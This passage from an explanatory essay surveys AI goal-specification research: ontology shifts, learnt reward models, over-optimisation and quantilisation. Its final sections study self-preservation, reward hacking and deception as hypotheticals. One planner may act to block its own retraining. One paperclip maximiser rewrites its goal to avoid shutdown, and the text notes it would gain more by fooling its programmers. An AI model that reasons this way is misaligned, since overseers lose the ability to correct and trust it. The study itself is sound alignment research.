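To find φ, the method also constructs a second map, from old states to new ones. If the two maps are good, translating a state of the new model into the old model, taking an action there, and translating the result back should give an outcome close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. A computer search then adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

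He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers there are five squares. The search found several solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column applies the same map to another goal, standing on the second square from the left.

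| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right-hand end | Utility if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the agent should stand at the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the agent gets half credit for standing in the middle. The old goal contained no distinction between squares unknown to the agent, so translating it requires a choice that the designer never considered.

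De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it becomes impractical for large models. A tray with 20 places, each with or without a paperclip, has 2²⁰ states, or about a million. A map between two models of that size has about a trillion entries. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, so it would not cover replacing the agent's camera with a different one. He leaves open what to do with continuous models and with models that divide time differently.

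He suggests that programmers could translate the goal into a family of possible models before they switch the agent on. This would deal with any ontology shift within the family. But they would have to specify the family in advance, so Millidge's second objection would apply again as soon as the agent needed a model outside it.

### The diamond maximiser

*Diamond maximizer*, a page on the wiki Arbital, removes most of the other difficulties from the problem. It asks for a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond if run on an enormously powerful computer. Diamond is easier to define than a paperclip. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. This definition does not involve human values, so if the problem is still hard, the complexity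 of those values cannot be the whole reason it is hard to give a machine a goal.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that the programmer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since physics may have more layers than anyone has found, or how the agent's model represents diamonds. The second problem is especially hard with AIXI because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its observations, and only the predictions have a known meaning. One program might predict well by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation does the predicting. A function that counted diamonds inside that program would have to find the civilisation and read its thoughts.

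#### An agent that believes only in atoms

A programmer could rule out such hypotheses by allowing only models made of classical atoms, each stored with its type (say, 6 for carbon) and a list of its bonds. The utility function would then count the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and it would work in every model the agent could consider.

But real atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics, so none of these models describes our universe. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer. It would place no value on diamonds in its own laboratory, because it would regard them as part of the simulation.

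A sensible agent would instead conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and gives no formula for it, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Rebinding can also require value judgments. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether to still count carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The definition of diamond above settles that question, but only because its author already knew about neutrons.

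The agent can run into this problem without discovering new physics. People think about an aeroplane in terms of wings when they design it and in terms of atoms when they study the metal, and a practical agent would also use several levels of description. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it found a new theory of matter.

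#### Finding the diamonds again

One possible solution is to limit the agent to models whose structure people can read, such as networks of causes and effects, and then search the model for whatever fits a specification. The specification for carbon might be a thing made of six each of three kinds of smaller things, joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The agent would repeat the search whenever its model changed. This is Hibbard's matching of specifications, and it considerably weakens Millidge's first objection, because the specification stays fixed and only the part of the model it picks out changes. But nothing the agent learns revises the specification, so the agent could still be a wrapper mind.

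The method works only if the description keeps picking out the right thing. A description of a paperclip as a piece of steel wire bent into loops also fits some springs and jewellery, and a planner would look for whichever matching object takes the fewest resources to make. If the agent sent doubtful cases to its programmers, it would have to recognise its programmers after an ontology shift, which is the same problem. Arbital accepts that people may avoid the difficulty in practice if the agent's representation is known and changes slowly enough for programmers to keep up.

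A commenter on the article doubts that diamonds are a good test, because the example is so simple that it tempts people to write the goal directly into a model of the world. The commenter thinks everyone already regards that approach as a dead end for realistic goals. A system that has learnt from its observations what a word refers to could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed. This is a good reason to doubt that ontology shifts must destroy an agent's goal, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to write the utility function by hand, because it replaces that function with a learnt one.

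### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a mismatch between a person's model of the world and a machine's, similar to the one between the old and new models of De Blanc's agent. People care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In statistics, these are *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. A person may want a stranger to be happy without ever finding out whether she is.

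People also want these things to be true, not merely to believe that they are. But the variables are defined only inside a person's model of the world, and the model may be wrong. Wentworth's example is somebody who wants ghosts to be happy. A machine can't satisfy this wish by making the person believe the ghosts are happy, and there are no ghosts to please. The *pointers problem* is to find out which things, if any, in the world or in another agent's model correspond to the variables in a given model, and to say what "correspond" means.

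The machine may predict badly if it uses the person's model of the world, but a better model of its own may not contain the variables the person cares about. For example, someone with a medieval understanding of living things could not rank plans that involve genetic engineering, even if the machine explained each plan.

Paperclips are a much easier case than ghosts because paperclips exist. Wentworth gives the example of trees. A pattern that occurs in many places helps anyone who notices it make predictions, so even a very different mind could discover that it can learn about other trees by looking at one. The same is true of paperclips, so the designer of a paperclip maximiser has good reason to expect the agent's model to contain a match, but still has to find it.

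### Utility without complete world states

Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that a utility function must take a complete description of the world as its input. The function then has to be defined on the most basic level of reality, which may be unknown to both the designer and the agent. Abram Demski argued against this assumption in his 2020 essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He prefers the approach of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns utilities to the same events it assigns probabilities to.

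An event here is anything that may or may not be true, such as "the storeroom holds 1,000 clips". The main requirement is that the utilities fit together. If events *A* and *B* cannot both happen, the utility of learning that one of them is true must be

U(A or B) = (P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)) ÷ (P(A) + P(B))

If a full storeroom has utility 1,000, an empty one has utility 0, and both are equally likely, then "full or empty" has utility 500. The agent can use these numbers without knowing what steel is made of. When it learns about atoms, it can divide "full" into more detailed events, whose probability-weighted average utility must still be 1,000.

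This removes one reason to think that an ontology shift leaves a goal without meaning. The agent with the classical atoms went wrong because its goal was defined only at the bottom level of its model, and an agent that values events directly doesn't need a bottom level. But the averaging rule doesn't fully determine the new utilities. It lets the agent value storerooms full of thick clips at 2,000 and those full of thin clips at 0, if they were equally likely. The designer also still has to identify the event "the storeroom holds 1,000 clips" in a model the agent learnt for itself.

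### Concepts that different models share

The designer's task would be easier if different minds tended to form the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves under what conditions one agent can be certain that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must satisfy a condition called *mediation*: it accounts for everything the observations have in common, so once it is known, one observation gives no further information about the other.

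Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whatever variable he uses. She has this guarantee exactly when her variable also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning it can be calculated from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

For example, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the contents of two boxes of paperclips from the same machine, and let the latent variable be the wire thickness the machine was set to use. Measuring the clips in either box reveals the setting. Once the setting is known, the scratches in one box give no information about the scratches in the other. The wire setting is therefore a natural latent, and any model that fully explains what the two boxes have in common must contain enough information to recover the setting.

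The proof is short if the conditions hold exactly. Alice's variable can be calculated from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone. Once Bob's variable is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two calculations are independent. But they always give the same answer, which is possible only if neither can vary. Bob's variable must therefore determine Alice's. For the other direction, Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, since each satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee covers these choices only if her variable can be calculated from each observation alone.

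If the conditions hold only approximately, as in most interesting cases, Bob's variable still leaves little uncertainty about Alice's. An earlier version of the theory used latents that the observations determined only with some randomness, which weakened the guarantee. The introduction to *Natural Latents* reports a proof that whenever a natural latent of that kind exists, so does one without the randomness. A forum post, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, gives an alternative proof of the paper's first theorem.

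The theorem requires a natural latent, which some pairs of observations lack. The total number of clips on two shelves, for example, need not be a natural latent, because the contents of one shelf may give no information about the other. So the design of a paperclip may carry over between models more reliably than the count, which the utility function needs. The theorem also requires the agents to agree on their predictions, but an agent often changes its concepts because its old predictions were wrong. They only have to agree about the observations in question, so a new theory of the atomic nucleus would do no harm if the old and new models made the same predictions about boxes of clips.

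Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, not what it is. Wentworth and Lorell point to several signs that concepts converge in practice, including that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples and that researchers can often combine parts of separately trained neural networks. But today's networks mostly learn from photographs and text that people produced, which could also explain why they form human concepts. An agent that learnt mainly from its own factories and instruments might form different ones.

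A modern language model can answer questions about paperclips, so it almost certainly has some internal representation of them. The designer still has to connect the utility function to that representation. If the utility function were based on the model's answer to "How many paperclips are there?", the planner could raise its score by changing the answer.

In the experiments on hidden objects, researchers could sometimes read a chosen quantity from inside a trained network, but they did it by fitting a classifier or a second network to examples with known answers. They did not need to understand how the network encoded the quantity well enough to write the translation by hand.

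## Learning the utility function from examples

Millidge concludes that designers will have to fit the utility function to examples because they can't write it in advance. They will collect situations, each with a judgement of how good it is, and train a model whose scores agree with those judgements. He expects any agent that plans by predicting futures to need such a *learnt utility function*, because predicted futures don't come with scores. The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* similarly argues that small errors in a written goal can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at using data to find the right hypothesis among a vast number.

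### Training a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a learnt utility function is a *reward model*. Designers usually train it on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two trays of paperclips is better than to give each tray a number. The model gives outcomes *A* and *B* the scores *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*), and the standard assumption is that a person prefers *A* with probability

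P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If tray *A* scores 2 and tray *B* scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose *A* about 73% of the time. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person chose *A* and 1.31 if they chose *B*. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained models this way on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers written by a language model.

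In the workshop agent's loop, the reward model replaces the utility oracle in step 5 and scores the futures that the world model predicts. Most language models instead use a reward model during training, when it scores finished answers and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model can then run without it. The closest common equivalent of a planner is *best-of-N*, in which a system generates *N* answers, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one.

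Board games require much less learning from examples, because their rules fix both the goal and the concepts. A chess program still has to score unfinished positions, since it can't search to the end of most games. Deep Blue did this with a formula that people had written, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, used a trained network. Either method can misjudge a position, but every finished game provides a correct result to check it against. The paperclip maximiser has no such check, because it will never receive a correct count of all the paperclips in the universe.

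### Dewey's value learners

A trained reward model gives one score and doesn't record what else the examples could have meant. Dewey's value learner keeps the alternatives. It has what he calls, in a passage that *value learning* quotes, "a pool of possible utility functions", and it gives each one a probability that depends on the history. *Learning What to Value* requires designers to supply only an account of what counts as evidence about the right function. The value of an action is

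V(a) = Σₕ P(h | history so far, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The outer sum is the same as in Dewey's observation-utility maximiser. The inner sum replaces the maximiser's single utility function with an average over all the candidates.

Suppose the workshop agent has two candidate utility functions. One counts pieces of wire bent into the shape of a paperclip, and the other counts anything that holds sheets of paper together. At first, the agent considers them equally likely. Its machine can make one of three products each day.

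| Product | Number per day | Bent wire? | Holds paper? | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of soft wire | 10,000 | Yes | No | 5,000 |
| Plastic clips | 12,000 | No | Yes | 6,000 |
| Steel clips | 7,000 | Yes | Yes | 7,000 |

The agent makes steel clips, which count under both candidates. Then its designer puts a plastic clip in a box of good examples. Suppose a designer who meant "anything that holds paper" would do this 30% of the time, and one who meant "bent wire" would do it by mistake 2% of the time. The probability of the paper-holding candidate rises to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.01), or about 94%. Plastic clips now have an expected score of 11,250, so the agent switches to them.

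The agent could also have asked the designer at the start. It would then have made 10,000 soft-wire clips or 12,000 plastic ones, depending on the answer, for an average of 11,000. Asking is therefore worth 4,000 more clips on average than making steel clips without asking.

This works only if the agent scores each future with the probabilities it would have after the answer. If it used its current probabilities, it would value the soft-wire clips at 5,000 and the plastic ones at 6,000, an average of 5,500, and would prefer not to ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows that a designer can easily make this mistake by changing one term in the formula. Another forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. If the drone evaluated asking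 by its present goal, finding out would have no value to it.

#### Avoiding the question

Armstrong also describes a subtler problem. An agent can either bake one cake or kill three people, and it thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be what it should value. It has worked out that its programmer will say "cake" if asked. If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay at 50% each, and it values killing three people at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills them without asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would try very hard to get the programmer to say "cake".

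The agent knows what the answer will be, but its present values don't reflect it. To fix this, Armstrong requires that no action can change the average probability the agent expects to give any candidate utility function later, whatever other fact we assume. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must then value cake now. The expected paperclip count already has this property.

A real system would get its evidence from people, whom it could influence. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing a design by imagining a button that rewrites human brains. The design is faulty if pressing the button would raise the agent's expected utility, even if the agent's only job is to sort pictures. The post also finds that value learners are computationally unrealistic and that their good properties tend to disappear when a designer approximates them.

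### Why a planner finds the model's errors

Any reward model makes mistakes, and a planner that picks the highest score tends to pick plans whose scores are too high. To see why, let *V* be a plan's true value and *X* the model's error, so that the score is

S = V + X

Suppose a plan's score is the sum of its true value *V* and an error *X*, which are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans then has an average score of about 4.6. Because *V* and *X* have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average, so the plan's true value averages only 2.3. For the best-scoring of a million plans, the average score is 6.9 and the average true value is 3.4. Searching more plans still helps, but the planner's average overestimate grows from 2.3 to 3.4. With a perfect utility function, the best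 plans would have average true values of 3.2 and 4.9.

A planner that chooses plans with high scores tends to choose ones with large errors, even if it has no intention of exploiting the model. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, true value would make up only a tenth of a high score, so the best of 1,000 plans would score about 10.2 but be worth about 1.0.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

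With normal errors, extreme mistakes are so rare that a very high score usually means the plan is good. This changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Suppose every error is at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds *x* is 1/*x*². The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then has an average score of about 56 but an average true value of about 0.08. For a million plans, the score rises to about 1,770 and the true value falls to about 0.003, hardly more than that of a plan picked at random. This happens because a very high score is much more likely to come from one huge error than from a moderately large error combined with an excellent plan.

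*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of plans scoring above a threshold approaches that of ordinary plans as the threshold rises. If the errors are instead sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

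They also examine the penalty that developers usually apply when they train a language model against a reward model. It penalises the model for moving away from the model it started as, with the distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Heavy tails can defeat this penalty. In the example above, an error greater than a million has a probability of one in a trillion. A system that behaved normally but produced such an error once in 10,000 tasks would raise its average score by at least 100 while its true value barely changed. Its divergence from the original would be only about 0.002.

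Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random sequences of text fragments, and used one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the reward models' errors are too. The researchers couldn't search all possible texts, so rare extreme errors may remain.

Even light-tailed errors can mislead the planner if their size depends on the plan's true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal and the error averages zero for every plan. Plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The highest-scoring plans are then almost entirely mediocre, and their average true value tends to 0. Similarly, a reward model that scores solid steel clips accurately but wire dust erratically could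 lead the planner to choose wire dust.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a system harder against a small model, its score from the large model rose and then fell. They called this *over-optimisation*.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the stand-in rubric's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak.

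The curve doesn't always turn down. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score makes all of them wrong but leaves the ranking, and so the chosen answer, unchanged. Over-optimisation depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answer the search can find.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 65 combinations of a task and a learnt reward model to see whether accuracy fell as the highest-scoring answer was chosen from a larger set, up to 32 per question. In six combinations, all of which involved writing computer code, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, it fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. On the other four tasks, which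 included mathematics and science questions, answers in the top eighth were never correct less often than average.

Best-of-*N* with 32 answers is a much weaker search than a planner that considers millions of plans. Gui and colleagues stress that a curve that rises up to the largest *N* tested doesn't show what happens at larger values. Their results show that learnt reward models often remain reliable under mild search, but don't establish that they would under a powerful planner.

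Robots choose among candidate actions more like the workshop agent does. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot controllers that generate several possible actions and pick one using learnt scores for safety and progress. The more candidates a controller generated, the more it favoured actions with over-optimistic scores.

### Correction, generalisation and drift

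Millidge sees two main advantages in a learnt utility function. People can use new examples to correct it after the agent has started work. It should also generalise about as well as the agent's other abilities, since designers would train both with similar networks and methods.

Some evidence supports the first advantage. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. People also have to notice a mistake before they can correct it. If clips that don't hold paper look right in every picture, the new examples will contain the same error as the old ones.

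Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices, then used these smaller models to select the best of up to 8,192 answers. The largest improvement in true quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the benefit of adding more comparisons shrank quickly.

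They also derived a theoretical ceiling that grows at this rate. If the true quality of answers is normally distributed and *M* is the number of comparisons, then even in the best case, where every comparison is relevant to every question, the average improvement can't exceed

√(2 × ln(1 + 2M))

standard deviations. With 600 comparisons, the ceiling is about 3.8. With 300,000, or 500 times as many, it is about 5.2. The theory also implies that the amount of search should grow with the data, because beyond a certain point more search can't bring any more real improvement and risks over-optimisation.

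This steady growth supports Millidge's expectation that learnt utility functions will improve in a regular way, though the improvement was measured against another model rather than human judgement. Even so, they may not keep up with the planner. A vision system mostly handles ordinary pictures, while a reward model must score whatever the planner found by searching for high scores. Best-of-64, for example, takes nearly half its answers from the top 1% of scores. A reward model could be as accurate on average as the agent's other parts and still fail on those answers.

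Continued learning brings problems of its own. If the workshop agent ruins most of its wire in the first month, its reward model may learn to predict a low score for everything, including a good new method that the agent then never tries. A long run of success can make the model score bad plans too highly. Designers can reduce both errors by making the agent try a variety of actions. But because new data can change the function, unrepresentative data can corrupt it, and the agent's goal may drift without anybody intending it.

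### Using the model's uncertainty

If a planner is likely to find errors, designers can make it rely less on high scores. One method is to train several reward models and penalise plans on which they disagree. Suppose five models give plan *A* scores of 5, 5, 6, 5 and 4, and plan *B* scores of 3, 2, 24, 4 and 2. Plan *B* has the higher average, 7 against 5, but only because of one model. A planner that uses the lowest score for each plan chooses *A*. The method fails if all five models learnt the same mistake from the same examples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites findings that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and proposes a method that needs less compute, which uses a single reward model and lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers.

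Another approach keeps the choice close to what the system would ordinarily do. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a version of best-of-*N* that avoids straying too far from ordinary answers, and proves that its performance doesn't fall as *N* grows. A simpler method, soft best-of-*N*, picks a plan at random but favours those with higher scores. In the robot experiments it helped only modestly, because no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error. Gui and colleagues found that soft best-of-*N* raised accuracy by about 9 points in the six failing combinations, as did limiting the number of answers.

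*Quantilisation* also avoids maximising the score. The agent ranks a set of ordinary plans by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. The table shows the average true value of the chosen plan under the two kinds of error from the earlier examples.

| How the agent chooses | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
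| The best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| The best of 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

Quantilisation sacrifices some value when errors are normal, but when they are heavy-tailed, the mildest selection in the table does best by a wide margin. A designer who doesn't know which kind of error the model makes has a reason to quantilise, but not so narrowly that most of the top group scored well because of errors.

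Quantilisation also limits harm that the reward model has missed. Picking from the top 1% of plans makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it is among ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in a million would cause a disaster, the chosen plan has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. This guarantee depends on ordinary plans being fairly safe, and it weakens if the agent quantilises repeatedly. Ten such choices could make a particular sequence of actions up to 100¹⁰ times as likely.

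Millidge suggests combining quantilisation with a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. In very unfamiliar situations, the uncertainty would be so high that the agent would have almost no preference between actions, and he considers this almost certainly safe. That seems too optimistic for an agent that is already running a furnace, where choosing actions at random could start a fire. The proposal also requires the uncertainty estimates to be right in exactly the situations where the reward model's scores are wrong.

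### Incoherent behaviour or a strange goal

Millidge also argues that a planner that exploits errors in its own reward model would harm itself more than anyone else. It would choose plans that fit random noise in the model, so its actions would be incoherent rather than aimed at a consistent alien goal. The agent could use its planning ability only as far as its utility function was accurate.

A commenter on his essay replies that the best choices under any utility function are coherent, however strange the function is. If a broken function gives high scores to silver spheres, an agent that maximises it will build silver spheres competently. To prove that this can happen, the commenter gives the example of a function that collapses until it depends only on the agent's sensors. AIXI with a suitable reward is, at least in theory, an agent that can pursue such a goal consistently. The commenter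 accepts that a function with sudden enough jumps might make an agent behave erratically.

Even then, the erratic behaviour may not last. Suppose the agent searches 1,000 new plans every hour, remembers the best it has found, and switches whenever a new one scores higher. Each plan's score is pure noise but stays fixed. In the second hour, the best new plan has a 1/2 chance of beating the old one, in the third hour a 1/3 chance, and so on. Over 100 hours, the agent changes its plan about four times on average, with nearly half of these changes in the first ten hours. After that, it mostly pursues one meaningless plan. Constant switching would need a further cause, such as an agent that forgets its earlier plans or a reward model that keeps changing.

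The experiments also suggest that the errors are often systematic, not random. In *Rubric Dropout*, the rubric score kept rising for hundreds of steps while true quality fell, which would be hard to explain if the errors were random. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes how a changed prompt raised a system's score for matching the desired explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the expected wording and was no better at finding defects. The tasks were short, so these results don't show that an agent could follow a mistaken goal through years of planning, but they give more support to the commenter than to Millidge.

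Millidge is right that errors limit what the planner can achieve by the designer's standard, and with heavy-tailed errors it may achieve nothing by that standard. But the errors don't limit its effects on the world, because an agent that builds silver spheres needs metal, energy and factories as much as one that makes paperclips.

### When training stops

Suppose a designer trains a reward model on a million examples, stops the training and gives the finished model to a planner. Nothing the agent learns after that can change how it scores a future, so it is a wrapper mind even though its goal was learned. The designer did not have to write the utility function, but the frozen model still needs input in a certain form, and an ontology shift could leave it without meaningful input.

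A value learner appears to avoid this because its opinion of the candidates changes with every observation. But *Value learners & wireheading* points out that the inner sum in Dewey's formula,

U*(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

is itself a utility function over histories. In the workshop, the designer could have calculated in advance how the agent would score 12,000 plastic clips after finding a plastic clip among the examples, and after not finding one. The agent learns which objects to make, but never revises the rule that tells it what counts as evidence. If that rule wrongly treats every object in the box as a good example, and somebody drops a screwdriver into it, no later explanation will help unless the rule already allows for explanations.

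A value learner is therefore a wrapper mind in the strict sense, though a much more flexible one than an agent with a fixed definition of a paperclip. An agent avoids being a wrapper mind only if somebody can change its utility function in ways the function doesn't already provide for, for example by retraining the reward model while the agent works. A planner that predicts the retraining will judge it by its present function, and may have a reason to prevent it. Armstrong proposes an agent that is indifferent to such changes. It maximises one utility function before the change and another afterwards, with a correction to its score so that it gains nothing by causing or blocking the change.

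## Whether a capable agent would keep one fixed goal

A planner with a frozen reward model is a wrapper mind, but building one that pursues a goal the designer chose is much harder. Even if nobody tries to build one, ordinary training might produce agents with a fixed goal, or agents that start without one might later turn into wrapper minds. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, and people who argue about wrapper minds often have different claims in mind.

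### Building one on purpose

Some game-playing programs already have the structure of a wrapper mind. AlphaGo's search looks for the moves most likely to win, and nothing the program learns could make it aim for a draw instead. nostalgebraist, who coined the term "wrapper mind" in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), treats such programs as rare exceptions that people made deliberately. They also play well without the search, when the network chooses moves directly.

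Millidge doubts that anyone could write the utility function in advance, except in games. In *AGI will have learnt reward models*, he adds that a frozen utility function, even a learnt one, eventually limits what the agent can do because it can't grow with the rest of the agent. Suppose the agent's world model learns to distinguish a million kinds of object, while its reward model still distinguishes only a thousand. Many plans that differ in the world model then get the same score, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. If the function does grow, its goal may drift. This difficulty matters less for a paperclip count, which needs few distinctions, than for a goal such as human welfare.

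### Why a fixed goal would arise at all

In an earlier post from 2022, nostalgebraist asked why AI safety writers so often assume that a capable agent will have one fixed goal. These writers often cite how quickly human abilities surpassed those of other apes as a model for what machines might do. But people aren't wrapper minds, since their goals change over time and they often welcome the change.

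Human abilities seem to be general tools that people can apply to one goal after another. Somebody might win a chess tournament, use the prize money to rent a car, and drive it to a shop for milk. This requires planning across several fields, but not a lifelong goal that directs all the planning. nostalgebraist accepts that an agent with a fixed goal would try to protect it, but points out that this doesn't explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal.

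The second post describes how human values mature. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty. A wrapper mind with the eight-year-old's goal would eventually understand how confused that goal was, but would keep pursuing it with an adult's abilities.

The human example shows that an agent can reach human-level ability without a fixed goal. It is weaker evidence about machines that are more capable than people, learn differently from them, or can edit their own programs.

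### How an agent would judge a change of goal

As Bostrom argued, a paperclip maximiser would judge any new goal by its current one, so it would rarely choose to value thumbtacks instead. Steve Omohundro also argued in 2008 that AI systems would try to preserve their utility functions.

Hibbard proves a version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He describes an agent by its *policy*, a rule that takes the history so far and returns two things: the next action and the policy to use afterwards. The agent can therefore replace its own policy at every step. The value of policy π after history *h* is

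V(π, h) = u(h) + γ × V(π′, ha)

where *a* is the action that π chooses, π′ is the policy it hands over to, and γ is the discount factor. The value of π′ after the action is its average over the observations that might follow. The agent picks the action and next policy with the highest value.

Hibbard shows that this agent always keeps its current policy. Suppose some other policy were strictly better. It would then have to be strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But in that situation, the current policy would already choose the best available action and successor, so no other policy could do better. The proof relies on three assumptions:

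- The discount factor stays constant.
- The environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it never switches between equally good ones.

The formula also scores every future with the same function *u*, whichever policy the agent is using by then. The proof therefore covers changes the agent chooses by looking ahead, but not changes caused by its past experience. Hibbard makes this point about beliefs, noting that the agent improves its predictions by looking back at its history, without first deciding that better predictions would be useful. A utility function that a training process keeps updating could change in the same way.

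### When a different goal makes more paperclips

The assumption that nobody can read the agent's program matters. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a paperclip maximiser that gains by changing its goal because others can see the change.

In the story, the agent realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

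Suppose the agent would make a trillion paperclips if it survived with its goal unchanged, but has only a 10% chance of doing so. It can then expect to make 100 billion. If changing its goal guarantees its survival and leaves half its resources for paperclips, it can expect to make 500 billion, so the change scores higher under its original utility function. With the other figures held fixed, changing is better whenever the chance of surviving unchanged is below 50%. The agent would do better still by fooling the programmers and changing nothing, so the argument requires that they can at least partly see its utility function.

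Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most such cases. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its utility function. They also describe several other ways to gain:

- Two agents have to divide $100, and both get nothing if they disagree. If one has visibly given itself an enormous penalty for accepting less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both have done this, neither gets anything.
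- An agent that visibly hates giving in to blackmail is a poor target for blackmailers.
- A paperclip maximiser expects to meet hostile agents, so it makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, and these count as paperclips under its original goal.

A series of such changes can lead an agent to work against its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that wants as many thumbtacks and as few paperclips as possible, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip by their shared goal, both agree. The former paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips, although each change looked good by the goal it had at the time. It could have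 prevented this by accepting later changes only if they were also good by its original goal, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal. An agent with a few strong rivals would probably modify it. If many equally matched agents were competing for survival and couldn't agree to limit the competition, each might replace nearly all of its original goal with whatever goals led others to treat it well.

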